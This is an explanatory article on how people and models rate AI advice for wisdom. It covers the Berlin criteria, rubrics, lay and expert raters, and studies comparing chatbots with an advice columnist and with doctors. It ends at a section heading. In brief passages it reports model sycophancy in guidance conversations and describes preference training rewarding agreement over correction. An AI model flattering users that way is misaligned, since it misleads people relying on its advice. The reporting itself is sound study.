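# Who Can Judge Whether AI Advice Is Wise, and How Their Ratings Go Wrong

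## What it means to rate advice for wisdom

A wisdom rating is a score or preference that a judge gives to a piece of advice for how wise it is. The judge, or rater, can be a person or a language model. Psychologists at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin began collecting such scores in the late 1980s to study wisdom in people. Researchers and AI companies now want something similar for advice from large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's maker, Anthropic, sampled a million conversations and found that people wanted personal guidance in roughly 6 per cent of them, for instance on whether to take a job or move across the world. Anthropic considers it an open question what good AI guidance is and how to measure it.

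### Why advice needs raters

Some advice can be checked against a correct answer. In *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) criticise chatbots for inaccurate medical information, a criticism that makes sense only where a correct answer exists.

Questions about how to live, what is right or which plan to pursue rarely come with an answer key. A typical example, given to participants in the Berlin studies, appears in *Manual for the Assessment of Wisdom-Related Knowledge* (Staudinger, Smith and Baltes, 1994). Joyce, a 60-year-old widow, has recently finished a degree in business management and opened her own business, a challenge she has been looking forward to. She then hears that her son is on his own with two small children. She is considering either giving up the business to live with him or arranging financial help so that he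 can pay for child care. Participants say what Joyce should do and consider, and what else one would need to know. Interviewers tell them beforehand that such tasks do not necessarily have a right or wrong answer. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning for LLMs, is likewise based on the observation that moral dilemmas, unlike problems in mathematics or programming, can have several defensible conclusions.

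It is hard to judge advice by how it turns out. If Joyce keeps her business and is content five years later, the reason may be the advice, a good economy or a new daughter-in-law, and nobody can know how her life would have gone if she had closed the business.

Separating the effect of advice from everything else that happens to people takes an experiment. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports one with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom, who talked for 20 minutes with the LLM GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, yet they gained no more in well-being than the control group. This is good evidence about the average effect of one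 conversation over a few weeks, but it cannot show whether a particular answer to a particular person was wise. A few weeks is also a short time to judge a change of career.

Counting how many people follow the advice doesn't help much either. In the control group, 59.5 per cent also reported following the chatbot's advice. Advice-seekers, the people whose own problem the advice addresses, do give some weight to reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. But people can also follow bad advice when its justification is plausible.

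Sound advice sometimes ends badly through bad luck, so even a known outcome can mislead a rater. *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* (Piran, 2026), a proposal for scoring AI advice that has not yet been validated, therefore includes a rule that later outcomes and hidden facts cannot make a justified decision inadequate. The rater has to judge the advice on what the adviser could know at the time.

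### What counts as wisdom in advice

The Berlin group started from a dictionary definition of wisdom, "sound judgement and advice in important and uncertain matters of life." For an adviser, this means roughly four things. A wise adviser knows how lives tend to go, considers the problem from several perspectives, including those of people who have not asked for advice, and takes into account what nobody knows yet. The adviser uses all this to reach a judgment that fits the case, so Joyce would get different advice if she were 30 or bankrupt.

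Staudinger and colleagues score answers on five standards, the Berlin criteria:

1. Factual knowledge of life: what people are like, how lives usually run and how institutions work.
2. Procedural knowledge: how to set goals, weigh options, find information and give advice.
3. Attention to life context: how a person's age, times and individual history bear on the problem and on one another.
4. Value relativism: people's values and aims differ, and the best solution depends on them.
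5. Handling of uncertainty: nobody can fully know the present or predict the future, and one has to plan and decide all the same.

An answer counts as wise only if it scores high on all five criteria. Staudinger and colleagues leave room for a small number of universal values, so value relativism here doesn't mean that all values are equally good. To score high on uncertainty, an answer needs more than a remark that life is uncertain. A wise person may postpone a decision while they can still get necessary information, but then decides on incomplete information and revises the decision if something unexpected happens.

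Other psychologists define wisdom differently, and Baltes and Staudinger (2000) concede in *Wisdom* that their method does not cover the whole meaning of the word. They point to Robert Sternberg's theory, which defines wisdom as using tacit knowledge to reach a common good by balancing one's own interests, those of others and those of the wider world. Igor Grossmann and colleagues surveyed wisdom researchers and used their replies to develop what they named the common model. *Wisdom in the digital age* describes this model as combining moral aspirations with a set of thinking habits, such as balancing viewpoints and knowing the limits of one's knowledge. *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life* objects that Grossmann and colleagues mention the earlier models only in passing, although Sternberg's is quite similar to their own. Other theories treat wisdom as a matter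 of personality traits, such as compassion and inner peace.

Researchers disagree about how much these differences matter. *Finding the Balance to Quiet the Striving* treats the models as compatible, each covering different components of wisdom. *How to measure wisdom*, a comparison of several tests, stresses that every test represents a particular theory and that the theories differ widely. Both can be right, because the models may well describe the same wise person, but their different emphases matter when a rater has to score a single answer. A compassionate reply to Joyce that shows no grasp of how a new business works would satisfy a rater who looks for compassion but fail the first Berlin criterion. Piran adds that good advice should change when a relevant fact changes but not when the user merely insists, a requirement that suits chatbots in particular.

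### Scales, comparisons and rubrics

A rater using a numerical scale scores each answer by how close it comes to an imagined ideal, regardless of the other answers. Berlin raters use a scale from 1 to 7, with written descriptions for 1, 4 and 7. On the uncertainty criterion, for example, an answer gets a 1 if it treats the future as fully predictable, a 4 if it discusses the uncertainty and makes good guesses about what is likely, and a 7 if it also deals thoroughly with ways to manage the unexpected.

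In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers and picks the better one, so they don't have to decide what a score of 5 means. But the result only ranks the two answers, which means a poor answer can win if the other is worse.

A rubric is a written list of criteria with rules for scoring an answer on each. For *MoReBench*, 53 experts in moral philosophy produced 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. In one scenario a friend has kindly cooked an unappealing meal, and the user asks whether to force it down. Each scenario has at least 20 criteria. Each criterion covers a single point and has a weight between −3 (critically detrimental) and +3 (critically important). An LLM judge, a language model that scores answers, then decides whether the reasoning meets each criterion. Reasoning scores 100 if it meets every criterion with a positive weight and none with a negative weight, and 0 if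 it meets every negative criterion and no positive ones.

With a rubric, experts do much of the judging when they write the list, so the scoring is quick and easy to inspect. But a good idea that no expert foresaw may earn no credit. Piran tries to address this by letting adjudicators, who do not know which system wrote an answer, accept an unforeseen course of action if it satisfies the scenario's conditions.

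Developers use ratings to evaluate a finished model and to train the next one. Anthropic did both. It used an automatic grader to check for sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm the user's views, conduct or self-image more than the case supports. The grader found sycophancy in 9 per cent of the guidance conversations and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. Anthropic then created relationship scenarios for training, had Claude write two responses to each, and had a separate copy of Claude grade how well the responses followed the company's written principles for the model. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor in relationship guidance, although Anthropic cannot say how much of the drop came from this training.

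A mistaken rating does more damage in training, where it can shape the advice that every user gets, than in an evaluation, where it produces a wrong figure that someone can later correct. For example, *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) describes how a model that learns from people's preferences can become sycophantic because agreement and reassurance often earn more reward than correction.

### Reliability and validity

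Reliability is how closely repeated ratings agree, whether they come from the same rater or different ones. Validity is how well a rating measures what it claims to measure, which here is wisdom. A measure can be perfectly reliable and have no validity. For example, if raters scored advice for wisdom by counting its words, careful raters would get the same score every time, but they would be measuring length, which doesn't make advice wise.

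Berlin scores are fairly reliable. Baltes and Staudinger report that many people reach a high consensus after some training. According to the 1994 manual, training on all the criteria takes six to seven days. In *Wisdom and value orientations*, ten trained students, two for each criterion, rated answers to a Berlin task. Their ten ratings had a consistency coefficient of .85, out of a maximum of 1, which reflects both agreement between raters and the tendency of the five criteria to rise and fall together.

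Validity is harder to establish. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* notes that nobody yet knows how well such scores predict what people do in their own difficult situations, and that people reason more wisely about a problem when they imagine it as someone else's. This matters less for advice, since an adviser's job is to think about someone else's problem. *Thin-Slice Measurement of Wisdom* discusses a more serious criticism, that the Berlin problems are vague and draw out general reflection instead of concrete advice. A person can reflect broadly on Joyce's situation without having any useful advice for her.

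The same question arises in tests of AI systems. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models wrote rubrics for 100 *MoReBench* cases, a task philosophers had done for the benchmark. The aim was to find out whether existing tests are sensitive enough to detect the moral reasoning that models can already do. If they aren't, a low score may reflect a weakness in the test rather than the model.

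### Two answers to Joyce

The two answers below are invented, as illustrations. Answer A is short:

> Keep the business, and help your son pay for child care. A business that you close in its first months is hard to reopen, but you can change what you give him at any time. If you moved in, you might have to move out as soon as he found a new partner. Stay with them for two weeks before you settle the details, and think again if the children are not coping.

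Answer B is longer and warmer:

> Thank you for sharing this, Joyce. That is a lot to carry at once, and your son and grandchildren are lucky to have someone who cares so deeply. There is no single right answer here, and whatever you are feeling is completely understandable. On the one hand, your business is the fruit of hard work, and it may give you independence and purpose at this stage of life. On the other hand, time with small grandchildren is precious, and being there for your son now could bring the whole family closer. Living together can be a joy, though it can also create tension over routines and privacy. Financial help may let everyone keep their own space, though money can be a delicate subject between parents and children. Some people in your position find fulfilment in family, others in their work, and many look for a balance. You may want to talk openly with your son, take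 time to reflect and listen to your heart. Whichever path you choose, you will be choosing it out of love.

To rank them, a rater would need facts the problem leaves out. Staudinger and colleagues list dozens of open questions about Joyce. Did her son's marriage end in divorce, separation or an accident? Has he asked for help, or does Joyce only feel she ought to step in? How far away does he live, and how is her health? Is the business a new beginning for her, or one of many challenges in her life?

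The ranking depends on such facts. If Joyce has savings and her son would rather hire a nanny than live with his mother, A suits her. If the children have just lost their mother and Joyce has put her last money into the business, A recommends help she can't afford and treats the death as a financial problem. B fits both cases equally well because it gives her no direction in either. Joyce knows many of these facts that a third party reading only the two answers would not.

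The rater must also know what earns points. Berlin raters score the themes, the range of options and above all the reasons, rather than the decision. In the manual's sample answers about Joyce, both the low-scoring speaker (1 to 2 points) and the high-scoring speaker (6 to 7 points) put her professional interests first. The low-scoring speaker has her keep her business and contribute to the cost of child care, wants no further information and sees no reason ever to reconsider. The high-scoring speaker suggests that she pay for a housekeeper, but regards this as a temporary solution, asks what the son wants and proposes a trial of one or two weeks.

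A recommends much the same thing as both samples. On the Berlin criteria, it would gain points for giving reasons, suggesting a trial visit and leaving room to reconsider, but lose points for hardly considering what Joyce values. B covers values and family relations more fully but includes almost nothing on how to decide under uncertainty, so neither is clearly better.

Piran proposes a rubric that runs from 0 to 4. An answer earns 1 for a consideration that it acknowledges but does not let affect the decision, and it earns nothing for length or words of caution alone. B would score near the bottom. A could also fail, because a scenario may require the adviser to ask a question before giving directions, and skipping a required question counts as a failure of procedure. In that case, a third answer that began by asking Joyce why her son is on his own might score higher than both.

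## Ordinary readers and advice-seekers as judges

Researchers often pay ordinary adults to rate advice online. These lay raters have no training in ethics, counselling or wisdom research. In several experiments, they rated AI advice at least as highly as advice from human experts. The meaning of that result depends on how well such raters can tell good advice from bad.

### The case for and against lay judges

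One reason to trust lay raters is that "wisdom" is an ordinary word. Even the Berlin group started from a dictionary definition. If specialists called a piece of advice wise and almost nobody else could see why, the specialists might be using the word differently from everyone else.

Lay people also have experience with the problems people seek advice about. Many have left a job or lent money to a relative, though few could check a mathematical proof. They also receive the advice and decide what to do with it. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) makes this last argument about medicine. Experts may dismiss an inaccurate answer that a lay person finds convincing and acts on, so a study that asks only experts will miss the danger.

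The case against lay raters starts from the fact that people can understand a word without knowing when it applies. Everyone understands "healthy", yet people go to a doctor to find out whether they are. Answer A, one of the two invented replies to Joyce, rests largely on the claim that a business closed in its first months is hard to reopen. A reader who has never run a business can't tell whether that is true.

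In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticises studies that compare chatbots with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. Marcus thinks that people who read quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah has thought about at length, and that it is wrong to assume their average judgment is more reliable than his.

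Haste and lack of knowledge need different remedies. Researchers can give hasty raters more time. Recruiting more raters and averaging their ratings only removes mistakes that differ from person to person. If most readers don't know how hard it is to reopen a business, a panel of 900 will make the same mistake as a panel of 90.

### Advice-seekers and third parties

The lay raters in these experiments are nearly always third parties who read a stranger's problem and an answer to it. An advice-seeker also knows facts that the written problem leaves out. If an answer assumes savings that she doesn't have, she will see that it is useless to her, while a third party may find it sensible.

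Joyce will also bear the consequences of her decision, which gives her a reason to read closely that a paid reader lacks. But people tend to prefer advice that agrees with them, so if she already wants to live with her grandchildren, she may rate Answer A lower for that reason alone. Her son knows things about his household that she doesn't, and he and the children will have to live with the decision even though they never asked for advice.

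A third party has no stake in the decision but knows only what is in the written problem. Researchers often try to compensate by asking raters to imagine themselves in the advice-seeker's place. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) told raters to imagine being the reader who had sent in the question. Shekar and colleagues asked people to imagine putting a medical question to their own doctor, and concede that this leaves out what a real patient knows about the condition and feels about the answer.

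Readers may be able to imagine some of what Joyce feels, but they can't know facts that the text leaves out. Two readers of the same text may picture her differently, one with comfortable savings and the other in debt, and they are then rating answers to two different problems.

### GPT-4o and the New York Times ethicist

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) ran two studies with third-party raters in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. In the first, 501 adults in the United States rated moral explanations from other people and from GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. They judged the model's explanations slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

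The second study replaced the ordinary people with Appiah and used a newer model, GPT-4o. About 900 people rated both sets of advice on 50 dilemmas without knowing that some of it came from an AI. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, with no significant difference in nuance. Maximilian Maier, who studies bias in LLMs, points out in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the four differences were slight.

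The five measures did not include wisdom. GPT-4o had no lead on nuance, which is probably the measure closest to wisdom because the Berlin criteria reward attention to a person's circumstances and to differences in values.

The comparison may also have favoured the model. Meincke and colleagues note that some of the columns date from the period covered by GPT-4o's training data, so the model may have been trained on Appiah's answers. It also used more moral and positive language than he did, which may explain part of its lead, according to The Decoder. Participants could often tell which texts came from an AI, so their attitudes to AI may have raised or lowered their ratings.

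An earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), compared GPT-4 with an easier standard, undergraduates. In it, 299 American adults rated moral evaluations from both without knowing which were which. They tended to find GPT-4's evaluations more virtuous, intelligent, trustworthy and rational, according to the British Psychological Society. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this result to style.

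### Perceived moral expertise

The title of the preprint by Dillion and colleagues claimed that GPT-4o "Outperforms Expert Ethicist in Providing Moral Guidance". The published title claims only that the model rivals the ethicist in *perceived* moral expertise, which fits the evidence better. Perceived moral expertise is how expert an adviser seems to people who read the advice, whereas moral expertise is the ability to reach sound moral judgments and give good reasons for them. High ratings are evidence of that ability only if the raters can recognise it, and the ratings cannot show that they can.

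*Limitations of Computational Morality* argues that proposals for artificial moral experts assume moral expertise is possible, and that this assumption still needs examining.

A model can have serious faults that its readers don't notice. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that LLMs have a stronger omission bias (a preference for doing nothing over acting) than people. The models also had a yes–no bias, favouring one of these two words whatever the question. Suppose a model leans towards "no". One user asks whether Joyce should close her business and another asks whether she should keep it. Each may get a well-argued "no" and rate it highly, although the two answers contradict each other.

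*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* treats consistency as a minimum requirement, since a reliable moral adviser must give the same advice on the same issue. Raters can check consistency only by comparing answers to several versions of a question, so those who read a single answer to each dilemma cannot notice a contradiction. Maier accordingly warns that a model's advice is not any sounder because raters score it above an expert ethicist's.

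Appiah attributes one such result to the AI's persuasiveness and to a "cultural average" that it found through its broad training, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the Wharton business school. If he is right, the AI's answers were close to what many raters already believed. That is a problem only where common opinion is mistaken, because raters are then likely to share the mistake and rate it highly.

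### A check against physicians' judgments

In medicine, researchers can compare lay ratings with independent judgments of the answers' accuracy. Shekar and colleagues took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where physicians answer questions from the public, and generated new answers with GPT-3, a model far weaker than current ones. Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate, answering yes, maybe or no. The researchers classed an answer as highly accurate if at least two physicians said yes and none said no. By this standard, 56 per cent of the answers were highly accurate and 44 per cent were of low accuracy.

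The researchers recruited 300 lay people for three experiments. The blind ratings come from 96 of them, who each read ten questions with answers. Doctors wrote some of the answers, and the rest were AI-generated, with either high or low accuracy.

| Lay rating | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is valid (share saying yes) | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
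| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The low-accuracy AI answers scored slightly higher than the doctors' answers on all four questions, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The doctors' answers may not have been their best work. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, notes that the doctors typically answer on the forum as volunteers and may have aimed to be useful rather than thorough. One doctor's advice on how an American football player should tape his fingers is full of typing errors. Participants also said they understood the AI answers better.

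Comparing the two groups of AI answers avoids these problems, because the same model wrote both. The high-accuracy answers scored higher on all four questions, but again the differences were not significant. Lay readers may have had a slight ability to detect accuracy that a larger study would confirm. Any such ability was too weak to help them much, since they still judged low-accuracy answers valid 87 per cent of the time.

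One published example suggests why errors are hard to spot. A patient asks whether lung reduction surgery will fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor says no, explains that the usual cause is a collapsed lung and describes the drainage tube that treats it. GPT-3 replies that the surgery may help but isn't guaranteed to. A reader who doesn't know the cause may mistake GPT-3's reply for sensible caution.

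The physicians' labels are an imperfect check. "Maybe" meant the information was debatable or depended heavily on the situation, so an answer with three maybes and one yes fell into the low-accuracy group even if it contained no error. The physicians also knew they were judging an AI. In another test, physicians who knew the source rated AI answers below doctors' answers, while six others who did not know the source found no significant difference. But a general prejudice against AI would lower the ratings of all the AI answers, so it cannot easily explain why some did better than others.

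Lay readers may be better at judging advice about life than medical advice. A reader needs no special training to see that Answer B, the long and warm reply to Joyce, never tells her what to do. But advice about life also depends on facts, such as those about leases, pensions or how small children cope with a move. The first Berlin criterion covers such facts, and readers may be as easily misled about them as the participants in the medical study were. A researcher who collects only wisdom ratings could not detect this, because there would be no accuracy labels to compare them with.

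### Expectations and source labels

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested how much users' impressions of a model depend on what it does. They assigned each of 162 people to one of six GPT and Claude models. Each person first saw a page introducing the model, but for two-thirds of them the page described a stronger or weaker model than the one they were about to use. Participants then used the model to recreate an image, write a message for a job application and invent funny acronyms.

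Before the tasks, people who expected a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, while those who expected a weaker one rated it at 4.79. Using the model narrowed this gap but did not close it. The quality of the finished work depended on the model's real capability, not on how the model had been described.

Morabito and colleagues then found that the change in each person's impression of the model depended on whether it had met their expectations (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on the two scales) and whether they had gained confidence in working with it (0.47 and 0.36). The quality of the work did not significantly predict the change on either scale (−0.01 and 0.11).

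The first of these results warrants caution. GPT-5 scored the quality of the work, and its scores correlated only weakly with those of human raters (about 0.30, roughly the same as the human raters' agreement with one another). Noise in these scores could have hidden a real link between quality and impressions. The link between expectations and impressions may look stronger than it is, because both come from the same person's questionnaire answers.

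None of the tasks involved advice, but the description affected people's behaviour most in the acronym task, which had no correct answer. Advice is open-ended in a similar way. However, everyone did the acronym task last, so the effect may instead have grown with time.

Meincke and colleagues studied the effect of knowing who wrote a piece of advice. They tested GPT-4 on 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, all published after the model's release, and gave it a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate so that differences in style would matter less. In a blind pilot study, lay participants chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's 59.6 per cent of the time. When people in the pilot, including a panel of ethics experts, rated individual answers for usefulness on a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-4's lead was only 0.11 points and not significant.

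The main experiment had 642 lay participants in three groups. The first group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI in 27.4 per cent of cases. The second group read both pieces of advice, knowing the source of each, and found the AI's more useful in 46.8 per cent of cases. The third group read the same advice without knowing the sources and found the AI's more useful in 53.7 per cent of cases.

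The first group answered a different question from the other two, so the rise from 27.4 to 46.8 per cent doesn't show that reading good advice changed people's minds. Someone may prefer to consult a person and still find a particular AI answer more useful. The second and third groups answered the same question about the same texts, so the gap of about seven percentage points between them is a fair measure of the source label's effect.

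In Shekar and colleagues' third experiment, source labels made little difference to most ratings. But people trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when they were labeled as coming from a doctor (4.55 out of 5) than from an AI (4.10). The doctor label did not significantly raise trust in low-accuracy answers.

Readers sometimes have good reason to consider who gave the advice. A patient who cannot check an answer, for example, can reasonably give weight to a medical licence. But the resulting rating is partly a rating of the adviser, so researchers who want to know how good the text is should hide the source. They should show it if they want to know how people will respond to a chatbot in daily life, because users usually know they are talking to one.

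### What lay ratings are good evidence of

Third-party ratings are good evidence of how advice comes across, including whether people understand it, trust it and think they would follow it. Developers need to know this because sound advice doesn't help people who don't accept it. But accepting advice doesn't guarantee any benefit, as the British experiment on GPT-4o's advice and well-being showed.

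Lay readers can also notice some faults that take no special knowledge to see. On four of the 20 dilemmas in the Wharton experiment, people who had read the labelled advice chose the AI less often than people who had read none. These were less emotional questions, such as whether it is all right to move unattended beach gear. Appiah gave clear directions on these, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. Meincke and colleagues noticed this pattern only afterwards, so it is only a hint that lay readers mark down advice that leaves them without a clear course of action.

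For the accuracy of the facts behind the advice, lay ratings are weak evidence, and a researcher needs someone who knows the subject.

The advice-seeker is the best judge of whether advice fits her circumstances, though researchers can learn more from her objections than from her praise. If she objects that an answer assumes savings she doesn't have, she has found a fault that a third party could not have, and researchers can confirm it from her bank statement. If she calls the answer wise, she may have recognised good advice, or she may have liked its tone or heard what she hoped to hear. Asking her what the answer got wrong about her situation is therefore more useful than asking her for a score out of seven.

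## Domain experts and philosophers as judges

Experts can check facts that lay readers cannot. But advice to Joyce involves contracts, savings, small children, grief and what a mother owes a grown son, and nobody is an expert in all of these. Researchers who recruit experts therefore have to decide what each one should check.

### What experts would find in the advice to Joyce

Answer A, which recommends keeping the business and paying for child care, assures Joyce that she can change what she gives her son at any time. A lawyer would ask who signs the contract with the nanny. If Joyce signs it, she may owe several weeks' wages after she wants to stop, which would make that assurance wrong. An accountant would want to see the business's debts before agreeing that keeping it open is the cautious choice. A child psychologist might doubt that Joyce can learn much from a two-week visit about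 how the children are coping, since they may behave differently while their grandmother is there.

A philosopher would look at the reasoning. Answer A recommends keeping the business because closing it is harder to undo than sending money. That principle is reasonable, but it is applied only to the business. If the children have just lost their mother, their grandmother can't get back the months when they most need her. Answer A also includes only two options, although Joyce could hire a manager, or her son could bring the children to live with her.

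The lawyer and the accountant would find almost nothing to correct in Answer B, the long, warm reply, because it makes few claims that could be false. A panel that only counted errors would therefore prefer it to A. The philosopher would object that B ends by telling Joyce she will be choosing out of love whichever path she takes, which is equally true of every option and so gives her no reason to prefer one.

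Together, these findings would not settle what Joyce should do. The accountant may show that the business can survive, and the psychologist that the children would do better with a grandmother in the house. Someone still has to weigh one against the other, and neither accountancy nor child psychology trains people to do that. Specialists may also give too much weight to what their own field studies. Philosophers study how to weigh competing claims, but people disagree about whether this makes their verdicts better.

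### Academics and clergy on The Ethicist

Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, compared experts with other raters on 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the column the Wharton researchers also used in their later experiment on source labels. Each dilemma came with Appiah's published answer and one from GPT-4. The raters were 100 paid participants from the website Prolific, 90 Wharton MBA students, and 18 experts: 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi.

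Some members of each group rated single answers for usefulness on a scale from 1 to 7. The others saw both answers to a dilemma and chose the more useful one. The researchers did not tell anyone that an AI had written some of the answers.

| Group | Raters (single answers / pairs) | Appiah's mean score | GPT-4's mean score | Choices in favour of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 50 / 50 | 5.05 | 5.06 | 311 of 517 (60%) |
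| MBA students | 39 / 51 | 4.27 | 4.21 | 135 of 263 (51%) |
| Experts | 6 / 12 | 4.94 | 4.92 | 61 of 110 (55%) |

Only the online participants had a statistically significant preference, but the experts may have liked GPT-4's answers just as much. The experts made only 110 choices, so the margin of error is about nine percentage points in either direction. The true margin is probably wider, because only 12 people made those choices.

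The experts spent a median of 39 minutes on the pairs, compared with 29 for the online participants. That is still only about four minutes for each dilemma and its two answers of more than 300 words each, so Marcus's complaint about hasty readers applies to this panel too.

The panel also mixed different kinds of expertise. A pastor may have helped many families in trouble without ever studying moral theory, while an academic may know the theory but have no experience helping families. Terwiesch and Meincke recruited the panel mainly through their personal networks. They asked everyone how useful the advice was and pooled all the scores. They concede that usefulness may have several parts, such as how compassionate the advice is and whether anyone can act on it. An expert who found an answer compassionate but badly argued could not rate those qualities separately.

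A single score can hide what a rater noticed. In one of the dilemmas, a 44-year-old man has never told his spouse, a hard-working doctor, about a trust fund that pays him $25,000 a month. GPT-4's answer encourages him to disclose it, partly because the spouse could have chosen to work less had they known about the safety net. But according to his letter, he has repeatedly told the spouse that they don't need to work, and the spouse keeps working because they love the job. A philosopher who checked the argument against the letter would mark this reason as weak. A lawyer would want to know what the couple have declared on their tax returns. A rater could give the answer a 5 for usefulness whether or not they noticed these issues.

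Averaging ratings also penalises unusual advice, as Terwiesch and Meincke point out. They suggest that someone seeking advice might gain more from two answers rated 7 and 1 than from a single answer rated 5, since she can ignore the bad one. The same problem arises when experts from different fields rate one answer. If a pastor gives it a 7 and an ethicist gives it a 1, the average of 4 makes them both seem lukewarm, although each may have seen something important.

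This study used a March 2023 version of GPT-4, so its near-tie with Appiah doesn't show how current models would compare with him.

### People who give advice for a living

Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) defined experts more loosely in *When AI Gives Advice*. They recruited 210 people on Prolific, 161 for one study and 49 for another, who said they worked as teachers, recruitment or careers advisers, human resources staff, therapists, counsellors, nutritionists, personal trainers or in similar jobs. The researchers call these participants experts but admit that they may not technically be experts. Nobody checked their qualifications in careers advice or therapy, and they were paid $8 an hour, whereas the Wharton experts received $250 each.

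The first study used 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. Each participant read two posts and judged four unlabelled answers to each: the comment with the most votes, another popular comment, an answer from GPT-4o and one from GPT-5. They scored each answer on six statements, including that it was likely to be effective and that it suited the person's situation. They then ranked the four answers for overall effectiveness, and again for benefit over the next few months. Both models' answers ranked clearly above both human comments, and the gap was wider in the long-term ranking.

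The study had no comparison group of lay raters, so it cannot show whether the participants' jobs affected their judgments. It also did not compare the professions with one another, though a personal trainer and a human resources manager presumably notice different things in advice about getting up earlier.

One of the posts came from a 31-year-old man with no job and few friends, who keeps fit and wishes he made a difference to other people. The top comment, a single line, suggests he become a fitness instructor. GPT-4o's answer lists five steps, such as setting small goals, building a routine and getting back in touch with people. One step mentions personal training as a possible career, but most of the list would suit almost anyone who felt stuck. A careers adviser could judge whether the man is likely to make a living as an instructor, but a primary school teacher probably knows no more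 about that than he does.

The participants scored GPT-4o slightly above the newer GPT-5 on every quality except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did a little better. Kumar and colleagues conclude that progress on general benchmarks doesn't automatically produce better advice. They may be right, but this result is weak evidence for it. The two models' rankings did not differ significantly on either question. GPT-5 was also set to low verbosity, which shortens its answers, while the settings listed for GPT-4o include no such limit, so participants may simply have preferred fuller answers. The researchers did not test this or any other explanation for GPT-4o's higher scores.

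The second study compared revisions made with and without such raters' suggestions. Participants in the first study had named one thing they would change in each answer. For 25 of the posts, GPT-5 revised both the top Reddit comment and GPT-4o's answer in two ways, once by following those suggestions and once by looking for gaps by itself. New participants from the same occupations tended to rank the versions made without the suggestions higher, for both the Reddit comments and GPT-4o's answers.

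The comparison with the professionals was uneven. The model was instructed to keep versions based on their suggestions within 15 per cent of the original length. For Reddit comments, those versions averaged 120 words, while the model's own revisions averaged 317. The extra length may explain the preference, and the professionals' suggestions may have been good.

### Dividing the work in health advice

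Developers of health chatbots can give different questions to different raters. *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Google did this for a chatbot that answers users' questions about their Fitbit data, such as whether they should go to bed earlier.

Eighteen generalists, all with at least a bachelor's degree, rated how helpful, accurate, relevant and personal the answers were. They stood in for users, who have to understand an answer before they can act on it. Fifteen physicians and scientists, from fields such as cardiology, sleep medicine and psychology, rated how safe the answers were and whether they agreed with medical consensus. The generalists did not rate safety because the team thought it required specialist knowledge.

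To rate safety, the clinical raters assumed that the user would believe the answer and act on it, then judged how serious and how likely the resulting harm would be. An accountant could rate Answer A the same way, by assuming that Joyce pays for child care every month and estimating how likely she is to run out of money. This task is more precise than rating A for wisdom, and someone else can check the estimate.

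Many statements about general wellness had no official guideline behind them, so the clinical raters looked mainly for statements that contradicted medical consensus. They sometimes disagreed and settled their differences in live discussion. A specialist's opinion is worth less on a question the field hasn't settled than on one it has, such as the right dose of a drug.

The generalists agreed with one another only when they had written guidelines. Their median agreement was 0.05 without guidelines and 0.75 with them, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Being similar to ordinary users evidently did not give them a shared idea of what "helpful" meant.

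Winslow and colleagues give sensible reasons for this division of labour, but they did not test it against an alternative. The generalists never rated safety, so the study cannot show how many dangers they would have missed. They might well have missed many, since the lay readers in Shekar and colleagues' experiment accepted most of the low-accuracy medical answers.

Users are also more likely than either group of raters to notice when an answer tells them nothing new. Before the first release, the team tested mainly for safety and factual accuracy. About 13,300 people then used the chatbot over five months, and some complained that its answers were obvious or repeated what the app already showed them. Such answers can be accurate and harmless, so a clinician checking for errors would pass them. Answer B has the same fault, and Joyce would notice it sooner than a panel of physicians.

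### Order effects in professional philosophers

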